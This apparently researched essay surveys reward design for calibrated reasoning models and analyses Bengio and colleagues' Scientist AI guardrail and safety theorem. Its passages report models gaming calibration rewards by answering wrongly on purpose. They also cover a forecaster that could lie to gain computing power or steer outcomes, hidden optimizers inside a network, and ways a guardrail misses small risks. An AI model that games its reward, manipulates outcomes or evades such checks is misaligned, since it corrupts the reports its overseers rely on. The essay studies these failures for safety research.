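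Later work has changed what the model predicts and how it reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next phrase, sentence or reasoning step, and another model judges whether the prediction matches the original in meaning. This removes the penalty for different wording, but the model still commits to one continuation. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends the approach to networks that reason by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) argues against next-token rewards because a passage of text, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has several valid continuations. This objection is strongest against a 0/1 reward, since a model trained with a proper score can divide its probability among the valid continuations.

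### Rewarding the gain in log-probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use such a score. Their method, developed mainly at NVIDIA, rewards a chain of thought by how much it improves the forecast of the next token:

reward = log p(next token | text, chain) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is the forecast that a slowly updated copy of the model makes without writing a chain. The reward is 0.92 if the chain raises the probability of the true token from 20% to 50%, and −0.92 if the chain lowers it from 50% to 20%. The average reward is the improvement in log score over answering without a chain. This is the value of computation from the earlier theory, with the copy's forecast as the starting point.

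RLP trains only the chain's tokens, without the supervised term that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used. It also scores one chain at a time, so its reward differs from the score of the full forecast. JEPO tries to close this same gap.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests before RLP and 36.0% after it, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. When all three versions then had the same post-training, RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining shrank to 2.6 points. RLP raised the average of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 42.8% to 61.3%, but the lead after post-training was only 2.8 points. Ordinary post-training could therefore also provide much of the early gain.

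Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with Dong and colleagues' 0/1 method on Qwen3-1.7B. With the same number of input tokens, RLP's average accuracy was 43.4% and the 0/1 method's was 41.7%. With equal computation, the averages were 42.9% and 35.7%. This suggests that a log score can teach reasoning at least as well as a 0/1 reward during pretraining. But the methods also differ in how they select tokens, and the tests didn't measure calibration.

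RLP did much better when it allowed long chains. With chains limited to 64 tokens during training, the average score was 11.5%, well below the untrained model's 34.2%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens it was 42.2%, and doubling that limit added almost nothing. The limit doesn't show how many tokens the model used, but the result makes it unlikely that a reward based on log-probability always eliminates reasoning. RLP has no supervised term that trains the answer directly, so the model can't raise its reward that way while its chains shrink. Whether the supervised term caused the collapse on long-form answers is still untested.

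## Rewards for stated probabilities

A model can also hedge by giving one answer and stating the probability that it is correct. An ordinary 0/1 grader scores only the answer, but developers could keep the outcome reward and also score the probability.

Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

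reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is a Brier penalty. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. On the 60/40 question, "A, 60%" earns an average of 0.36, "A, 100%" earns 0.20 and "B, 40%" earns 0.16. The model still commits to A, but it no longer gains by claiming certainty. The average reward is exactly twice that under a grader that draws a confidence threshold at random, so the two schemes reward the same behaviour.

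### Why the penalty must be bounded

The Brier penalty alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence receives no penalty, whereas an honest "A, 60%" receives a penalty of 0.24 on average. When Damani and colleagues further trained an outcome-trained model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and it wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

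The bonus for a correct answer has to outweigh the incentive to give a nonsense answer with 0% confidence, which avoids any penalty. At a stated confidence of p, the Brier penalty for being right exceeds the penalty for being wrong by 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under a log penalty, the difference has no upper limit. With a bonus of 1, "A, 60%" then averages 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while nonsense with 0% confidence scores 0. Nonsense scores higher on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A bonus of 5 lowers that figure to about 2%, but no finite bonus removes the problem.

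Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, and could either predict the next draw or answer "−1" with 0% confidence. Under the log version it answered "−1" almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right. Under the Brier version it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions the log version did not fail this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

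An unbounded penalty can still be unsafe. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models can learn to answer wrongly on purpose for some of the questions in practical datasets. Reward schemes that mathematically rule this out also made it less likely in the paper's experiments.

### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

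In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then calibration error.

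| Training data and test | Base model | Outcome reward | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, same dataset | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, three mathematics datasets | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

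RLCR greatly reduced calibration error, with almost no loss of accuracy on the kind of question it trained on. The outcome-trained model's calibration errors were close to its error rates (0.37 on HotpotQA, where it got 37% wrong), which means it stated nearly 100% confidence on everything. Its training never rewarded stated confidence, which the researchers obtained by adding a line to each finished response asking for it. The base model was already badly overconfident when asked. Outcome training lowered its calibration error on the kinds of question it trained on, where accuracy rose sharply, but raised it on the other datasets.

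The outcome-trained model's responses still contained useful information about their reliability. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-weight model to read those responses and predict which were correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the six other datasets, slightly higher than RLCR's. A developer who has only an outcome-trained model can therefore recover much of the missing confidence information, but must run a second model to do so.

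RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar questions is still large, at 0.21. Its results also depend on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, against 0.38 for outcome training, but with Qwen3-8B the gap was smaller, at 0.23 against 0.36. RLCR also gives a confidence in only one answer, which is less than a full forecast. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to a question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on other datasets, although only one of the answers could be right.

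In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and found a smaller benefit from RLCR. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for RLCR and 0.19–0.26 for outcome training. They measured the outcome-trained models' confidence by how much repeated samples agreed, which detects hedging that a stated number misses. So part of RLCR's large lead in the original experiment probably comes from asking the outcome-trained model for a number it had not been trained to give.

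The same paper shows that RLCR's stated confidence varies between responses that give the same answer. Yu and colleagues propose dropping the stated confidence. Their reward favours correct responses that agree with the rest of the group and wrong ones that disagree with it, and it lowered average calibration error to between 0.11 and 0.13. But if a question has only two possible answers, the agreement term rewards both equally, so it would not stop a model drifting from a 60/40 split between them to certainty in one.

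### The incentive to search

An honest model earns an average of p² under RLCR, so the value of further work is the expected increase in p². The first three rows below use the same pieces of work as the earlier comparison of scoring rules.

| Work | Outcome reward | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From even odds, find the answer | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| From even odds, run a weak check that moves the belief to 60/40 one way or the other | 0.10 | 0.11 |
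| From 60% on A, run a check that moves A to 75% (one time in four) or 55% (three times in four) | 0 | 0.0075 |
| From a best answer with a 10% chance, find one with a 50% chance | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Under RLCR, a model that goes from even odds to knowing the answer gains 0.75 in expected reward, 0.5 because it is right more often and 0.25 because it no longer incurs a Brier penalty. The outcome reward rises by only 0.5, but the comparison depends on scale, since RLCR's rewards run from −1 to 1 and the outcome reward's from 0 to 1. Halving RLCR's rewards to give both the same range reduces its gain to 0.375, which is below 0.5, as the theorem by Li and colleagues requires.

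The last row shows a weakness in RLCR. Raising the chance of success from a to b increases the expected reward by b − a under the outcome reward and by b² − a² = (b − a)(a + b) under RLCR. At its original scale, RLCR therefore rewards progress more than the outcome reward does when a + b is above 1, and less when it is below 1. Going from a 1% to a 10% chance gains 0.09 under the outcome reward but only 0.0099 under RLCR. The incentive to improve is therefore weakest at the start of a hard problem, when the chance of success is low. Doubling the bonus for correctness would fix this. An honest model would then earn p + p², so every improvement would gain at least as much as it does under the outcome reward.

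Response lengths don't suggest that RLCR suppressed reasoning. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues report that responses averaged 249 tokens with RLCR and 92 with outcome training. Most of the difference was the uncertainty analysis that follows the answer. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, it used 113 tokens, its accuracy hardly changed (61.7%) and its calibration error rose to 0.09. RLCR also used more tokens than outcome training in all three model families that Yu and colleagues tested. However, these are short responses to factual questions, and longer text doesn't necessarily involve search.

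### A proper score with an improper update

A strictly proper reward does not guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm can distort it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast random yes/no outcomes, using as the reward the log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Models trained with GRPO still became extremely overconfident.

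The cause is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the model is asked the 60/40 question, and half of its responses state 60% for A and half state 90%. Under the log score, a 90% response gets 0.41 more reward than a 60% response when A is correct and 1.39 less when B is correct. On average it gets 0.31 less, so training should make 90% responses less common.

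But every response in a group faces the same outcome, and the standard deviation is larger when the rewards are further apart. After the division, the 90% forecast has an advantage of +1 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. Its average advantage is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

so training makes it more common. The division has removed the size of the loss, leaving only how often each forecast wins, and an overconfident forecast on the likelier side wins more often. The Brier score would give the same +0.2, since it ranks the two forecasts in the same order. This is also the push toward A that a plain 0/1 reward gives.

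The effect is weaker in larger groups with many different forecasts, and it depends on where those forecasts lie. Bereket and Leskovec calculate that the division does little harm while forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%. Once the forecasts gather on one side of 50%, the penalty for overconfidence shrinks, so they move further from 50% and the penalty shrinks again.

They tested this on two tasks. In the first, 10,000 artificial questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes", and a minimal model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells, using results from a real CRISPR experiment.

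| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, and PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, but neither divides by the spread of the rewards. On the artificial task, the model trained with GRPO stated a probability of 1% or 99% in every category, depending only on whether the true rate was below or above 50%. Accuracy was the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the failure.

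Removing one operation repaired the forecasts in both tasks, which is strong evidence that the operation caused the problem. However, the tasks were narrower than the likely uses, since all outcomes were yes/no and the CRISPR data contained equal numbers of each by design. The researchers also evaluated the GRPO model late in training, although its reward on held-out data had begun to fall early. Stopping sooner might have reduced the problem.

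### Forecasting news events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already encountered this problem with a Brier reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned, and stated a probability. They showed it the questions in date order, and only once each because repeated passes would have let it memorise the outcomes.

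With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. A forecast of exactly 0 is hard to justify for something that could happen, but other extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since some questions asked about unlikely events, such as whether London's highest temperature would fall within a narrow band. When the model was trained without the division, its reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, then trained on another 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

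The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. The Brier score here is a loss, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

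ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline and does not divide by the spread. Training on single, noisy outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, and a fairly small model outperformed o1, though market prices were still far better. The penalties and the combination of forecasts also contributed, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the Brier reward alone. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later applied proper scores to the larger Qwen3-32B and also reports better Brier scores.

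Damani and colleagues dropped the division from their training, citing this work. They therefore showed that RLCR's reward produces good calibration with the modified algorithm, and a developer who used the same reward with standard GRPO might not get the same result.

### Separating the reasoning from the confidence

RLCR uses one reward to update every token in a response, so a badly chosen confidence also makes the reasoning before it less likely. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that this is harmful because training for accuracy and training for calibration change an overconfident model's weights in opposite directions. Their proof assumes that correct responses have higher confidence than wrong ones. Lowering average confidence then shifts probability toward low-confidence responses, which are more often wrong.

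The proof has a gap because it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises accuracy by one point, but it raises average confidence by at most one point and usually by much less. Better accuracy therefore tends to reduce overconfidence. The proof also doesn't contradict the theorem behind RLCR, under which giving the most probable answer with calibrated confidence still earns the highest reward.

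The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with RLCR, then asked both versions to state their confidence. The RLCR version solved more problems than the GRPO version on the three easier tests, where the models solved more than half the problems. On MATH-500, for example, it solved 90.2% against 88.0%. It solved fewer on the two hardest tests, with 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% against 28.3% on AIME 2025.

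RLCR rewards progress on hard problems only weakly, which would produce this pattern even if the gradients did not conflict. When the model states a confidence of q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, which is only 0.4 at 20% confidence. Under the outcome reward, the difference is always 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would offset some of this weakness, if these runs kept that step. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

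The proposed remedy, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the 0/1 outcome reward, and the tokens that state the confidence receive a calibration reward. A mask restricts each reward to its own part's tokens. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, asked for a confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
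| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are good evidence that separation helps within this method. The advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. Responses were about as long under DCPO (1,292 tokens) as under GRPO (1,300 tokens), up from 1,034 before training. We should expect this because the reasoning tokens receive the same outcome reward under both methods.

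DCPO's calibration reward is not proper, however. It is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the response's own grade and the share of its group that was correct. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question are correct and it can't tell which. The target is 0.8 after a correct response and 0.3 after a wrong one. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, so the model does best by stating 80% rather than 60%. Ma and colleagues prove that separated training gives honest confidence when the score is strictly proper. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain DCPO's low calibration error, which is an empirical finding.

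Joint training gave better calibration than separate training in one experiment on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues started from an outcome-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, the joint method. They suggest the outcome-trained model may have been a poor starting point because it had already lost much of its variety.

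Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-weight model to forecast which team would win a game of American football from the state of play. When they trained it on the Brier score against each game's actual result, a single result was too noisy a target, and optimizing the final number made the chain of thought incoherent. They replaced the result with the share of past games in a similar state that the team had won. They also kept updates away from the reasoning, either by masking it or by having the model state a number directly.

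When it answered directly, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without special training. Masking kept the reasoning coherent, so the forecast followed from it. But masking gives the model no reward for better reasoning, so any useful search has to come from earlier training.

Noise in single results should not by itself bias a forecaster, because the same forecast gets the best expected Brier score whether it is scored against single results or the true rate. Bereket and Leskovec obtained good calibration from single outcomes once they removed GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in each group. A target based on past games would prevent this bias even with standard GRPO, because the target doesn't change from one group to the next and the division therefore can't favour either side.

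The language model only matched the Brier score of a simple table of past results, so it added nothing to forecast accuracy in this test. The method also needs many past cases in nearly the same state, which a forecaster of one-off events doesn't have.

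## What Scientist AI requires of its Predictor

A proper scoring rule and a suitable training algorithm can teach a model to report honest probabilities. Scientist AI also requires that no forecast earn reward because of what it causes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents. They argue that, to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues restated the design as formal definitions and numbered requirements. These specify what each part must do but don't give a complete method for building it.

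### Facts and reported claims

People often write false things, so Scientist AI's training data is marked as one of two kinds. Factual records contain direct measurements, program outputs or proven results. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. Bengio and colleagues would record only that the society said this in 2025.

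*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim. If the records were marked as claims people made, a model would mainly learn about the people who wrote them.

The data then contain the claim but not whether it is true, so the Predictor has to infer that. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the record, which could also include the author's motives or a common mistake. Training therefore has to produce a probability for X itself, even in fields such as history, where nearly all the evidence consists of reports. Users later ask their questions in the factual form and receive the probability that X is true.

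This works only if the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning in those fields. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many separate reports and so summarise the data compactly. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a statement changes its probability.

### From a question to a released answer

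The Predictor aims for a posterior based on a prior that favours simple theories, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The posterior forecast is the average of the theories' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose two theories have equal posterior weight, and the first gives an action a 5.9% chance of causing serious harm while the second gives it 0.1%. The posterior probability of harm is 3%. A model that had chosen the second theory would report 0.1%, and the 2025 proposal describes this kind of arbitrary choice as a safety hazard.

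The Predictor can answer in one pass through its network, or it can use the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a lemma, a smaller result that would help to prove it. The Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 70%. It gives the conjecture 95% if the lemma holds and 20% if it doesn't. The combined answer is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5%

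If the immediate answer was 60%, the two answers conflict, and the training objective should penalise the inconsistency. An ordinary chain of thought might simply assert the lemma and report 95%.

A guardrail then decides whether to release the answer. The designers describe a harmful event H in words. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, obtains two forecasts from the Predictor: the probability of H if the program releases the answer, and the probability of H if it doesn't. It compares them as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)):

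rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If the rise reaches a chosen threshold, the program returns the symbol "noprediction". In an example from LawZero, a user submits the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the statement a 55% probability of being true, but it also gives a 30% probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds the 55% figure. The same comparison can screen a separate AI agent's proposed actions against a safe default.

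### What the guardrail loses when the Predictor commits

Suppose an action raises the chance of serious harm from 0.1% to 3%. The log-odds rise by 3.4, from −6.9 to −3.5, so the odds grow about 31-fold. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action.

Now suppose the Predictor gives only committed answers. Harm is unlikely with or without the action, so it answers "no harm" both times and the reported rise is zero. (The formal version keeps probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite log-odds, but it adjusts both forecasts in the same way.) The guardrail would miss every increase in risk that stayed below 50%. The Predictor would still be right 97% of the time about actions like this one, so an accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem.

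The outcome reward encourages this mistake. When the chance of harm is 3%, a model that answers "harm" 3% of the time earns 0.942 on average, and one that answers "harm" 0.1% of the time earns 0.969. Proper scores favour reporting 3%, but some do so much more strongly than others. Reporting 0.1% instead lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0017 and the expected log score by 0.073. If the two scores are scaled so that moving from even odds to certainty in the correct answer gains 0.5 under both, the log score still penalises the mistake about 30 times as heavily. Both expected scores are highest when the model reports the true probability, but a training run of limited length could easily neglect small risks under the Brier score. Bengio and colleagues address part of this by requiring that questions about harm make up a minimum share of training.

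### Two requirements on training

Under Requirement 3.34, the objective J that training minimises must be zero when the Predictor's forecasts equal the posterior on every question, and greater than zero otherwise. This makes the posterior the only optimum.

Requirement 3.36, the consequence requirement, forbids training from favouring a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely wanted by somebody. This applies to the objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training can penalise it for a wrong election forecast, but can't reward it for changing who wins.

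Requirement 5.4 states the same idea mathematically. Some relabellings of possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin flip, leave the past and the prior unchanged. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. An objective that gave a Predictor a higher score because its answers led to heads would fail this test, since the swap would change the score.

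### Testing the outcome reward

Neither requirement mentions 0/1 rewards for reasoning models, so what follows applies them to a case that Bengio and colleagues do not work through.

Training with the outcome reward doesn't meet the requirement that the Predictor give posterior probabilities. On a fixed set of questions where answer A has a 60% posterior probability and answer B has 40%, the model maximises its expected reward by answering A every time. At 50/50, any mix of the two answers is optimal. The reward also doesn't depend on any probability the model states, so it doesn't train that number to match the posterior.

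Mathematics problems are a partial exception, because the posterior puts all its probability on the right answer. A model that always finds that answer both maximises the outcome reward and matches the posterior. The two conflict only when the model can't finish the calculation. An outcome-trained model may therefore match the posterior on problems it can solve and be badly overconfident on the rest.

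A proper score doesn't automatically meet the posterior requirement either. Two theories can fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases, and the 2025 proposal points out that ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for putting all its probability on one of them. It suggests using generative flow networks, which learn to sample each theory in proportion to its weight. If two theories have weights of 60 and 40, a reward maximiser would always choose the first, while a well-trained flow network would choose it 60% of the time. Researchers have used these networks to approximate posteriors over causal theories, but only for short theories in narrow domains.

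The outcome reward does not appear to break the consequence requirement. The grader compares an answer with a file that existed before training began, so nothing the answer might cause in the world affects the grade. The 2025 proposal similarly allows that reinforcement learning could in principle tune a system's settings if the environment is static and stays inside the computer. The mathematical version of the requirement is harder to check. If every graded question concerns the past, relabelling the future leaves the objective unchanged. But Requirement 5.4 also covers each update, and a network uses the same weights for questions about the past and the future. Log loss raises the same difficulty, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to certify from a model's behaviour.

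Rewards from live interaction depend on what the model's outputs caused. Examples are user ratings of an answer, success at a task on a real website, and the choice among saved models based on their errors after release. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio recalls showing reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read "Reinforcement learning is evil." His reason is that training a system to achieve something in the world can produce goals that nobody chose. This criticism applies much more to live rewards than to rewards based on a fixed file of mathematics answers.

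### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A proper score does not protect against error if the forecast affects the outcome. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the released forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance that the number moves up equals that forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct.

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on this process by computing Brier scores from what happens after each release. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on average and a forecast of 75% scores 0.625, although both are perfectly calibrated. Training therefore favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable. In the interview, Bengio describes a large-scale version of this problem, in which a system rewarded for accuracy far into the future could gain by lying now to get more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict.

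The same process shows what consequence-invariance rules out. Suppose a Predictor steers the number toward +10 by giving "up" a probability of 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. At both +5 and −5, it gives "up" 75%. This violates the required symmetry, under which "up" at −5 must have the same probability as "down" at +5, which is 25%. The symmetry ensures that any pull toward +10 comes with an equal pull toward −10, but it still allows steering toward 0. Requirement 5.4 applies to the training process, so an imperfect Predictor partway through training need not have the symmetry.

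For released forecasts, the design includes the release in the question, as in "If the program announces 70%, what is the probability of 'up'?" This question has one correct answer. If several announcements would each come true, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

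### Forecasting with limited computation

No real Predictor can compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore define epistemic caution, which limits how often the Predictor is confident when the posterior is not. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.1, reporting 3% when the posterior is 20% is a failure.

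This test is one-sided and allows a Predictor to be uncertain about what it can't compute. If a Predictor can't compute a product and gives 10% to each possible value of one of its digits, it passes at ρ = 0.1, even though the posterior gives the correct value 100%. It would fail if it put 99% on a wrong value.

The guardrail needs a much stricter level than ρ = 0.1. At that level, reporting 0.1% when the posterior is 3% doesn't count as a failure, because 3% is below 10%, but it does count at ρ = 0.02. Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become rare at every level as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The result also covers only typical questions, so someone who searches for rare overconfident answers may still find them.

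When a fast answer isn't good enough, the Predictor can average over statements that the Explainer proposes, sampling whether each one is true. This takes more computation, and small risks require many samples. Suppose an action is harmful only if a machine has a hidden flaw, which has a probability of 3%. With 20 random samples, there is a 54% chance that none includes the flaw, in which case the average shows no risk. Including the flaw at least once with 95% probability takes about 100 samples. Deliberately sampling rare hazards more often and correcting for this in the average would help, but only for hazards that the Explainer proposes.

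The 2025 proposal compares training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, because the network may give almost no probability to a good theory it has never tried. The proposal suggests giving the network every theory that human scientists have already put forward. This would stop it from overlooking known theories, though it wouldn't reveal unknown ones.

The guardrail can also allow for error. If the Predictor's estimate is within two percentage points of the posterior, the program can add two points to each estimate of harm before deciding. A two-point error bound would be excellent for a weather forecast, but it means that a reported risk of 0.1% could really be 2.1%, a difference of 3.1 in log-odds. A cautious program would then have to withhold almost everything. A useful margin requires much more precise estimates of the Predictor's error on rare events.

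The main gap in the design is how to estimate computational uncertainty. The 2025 proposal suggests using confidence intervals to express it, and the 2026 paper leaves its measurement to future work. Logical induction offers a standard for such uncertainty, but no practical way to calculate it.

### Searching for an answer and planning an action

The Explainer searches by generating possible explanations for the Predictor to evaluate. A proper scoring rule rewards this search whenever it improves the forecast, so the design can hedge without giving up search.

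Planning uses much of the same machinery. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed. A chess engine and a Predictor that estimates White's chance of winning may examine the same moves, so the number of moves examined doesn't distinguish them. The engine selects and plays a move because it leads to a win. The Predictor examines moves to make its estimate more accurate, and training gives it no more credit for a White win than for a loss.

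The 2025 proposal defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no such preference, but giving one class double weight in training creates one. If A has a 60% chance and B has 40%, doubling the weight on A raises the forecast for A that minimizes the loss from 60% to 75%. The outcome reward treats A and B alike, so the committed answers it produces don't reflect a goal in this sense. A model can therefore be overconfident without being goal-directed, and perfectly calibrated beliefs don't rule out goal-directedness, since a planner can have them too.

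A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this risk and says that generating highly probable plans could also bring back the dangers of reward maximisation. It suggests screening the plans with a guardrail and asking questions about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence. A Predictor without goals is therefore a safer component, but the system built around it could still be unsafe.

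### Hidden optimizers and the safety theorem

Even if training never rewards consequences, a network might still develop a hidden optimizer, a process inside its weights that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either show up in the Explainer's statements, which people can inspect, or produce a coordinated pattern of wrong forecasts, which the training objective penalises. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words. Their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting this latent knowledge.

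Their main theorem puts a limit on the risk. It calls a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The posterior provides the measure of the rise. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we grouped all randomly initialised Predictors by their loss, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

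The proof takes only a few lines of algebra once C is known to be finite, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

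That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, but one fault can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that rounds every small risk down to zero would misjudge all 10,000 turns without any hidden plan. If one Predictor in 100 had this fault, the relevant share would be 1%. Outcome rewards encourage this fault. A proper scoring rule penalises it, but the Brier score's penalty is so small that a Predictor could have the fault and still score well overall.

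The argument for a small C is that nothing steers training towards dangerous Predictors when it has no signal about consequences, though it could still concentrate on them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice, and testing for dangerous Predictors could show that R is large but not that it is small.

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
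| Confident errors become rare with more training | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed |

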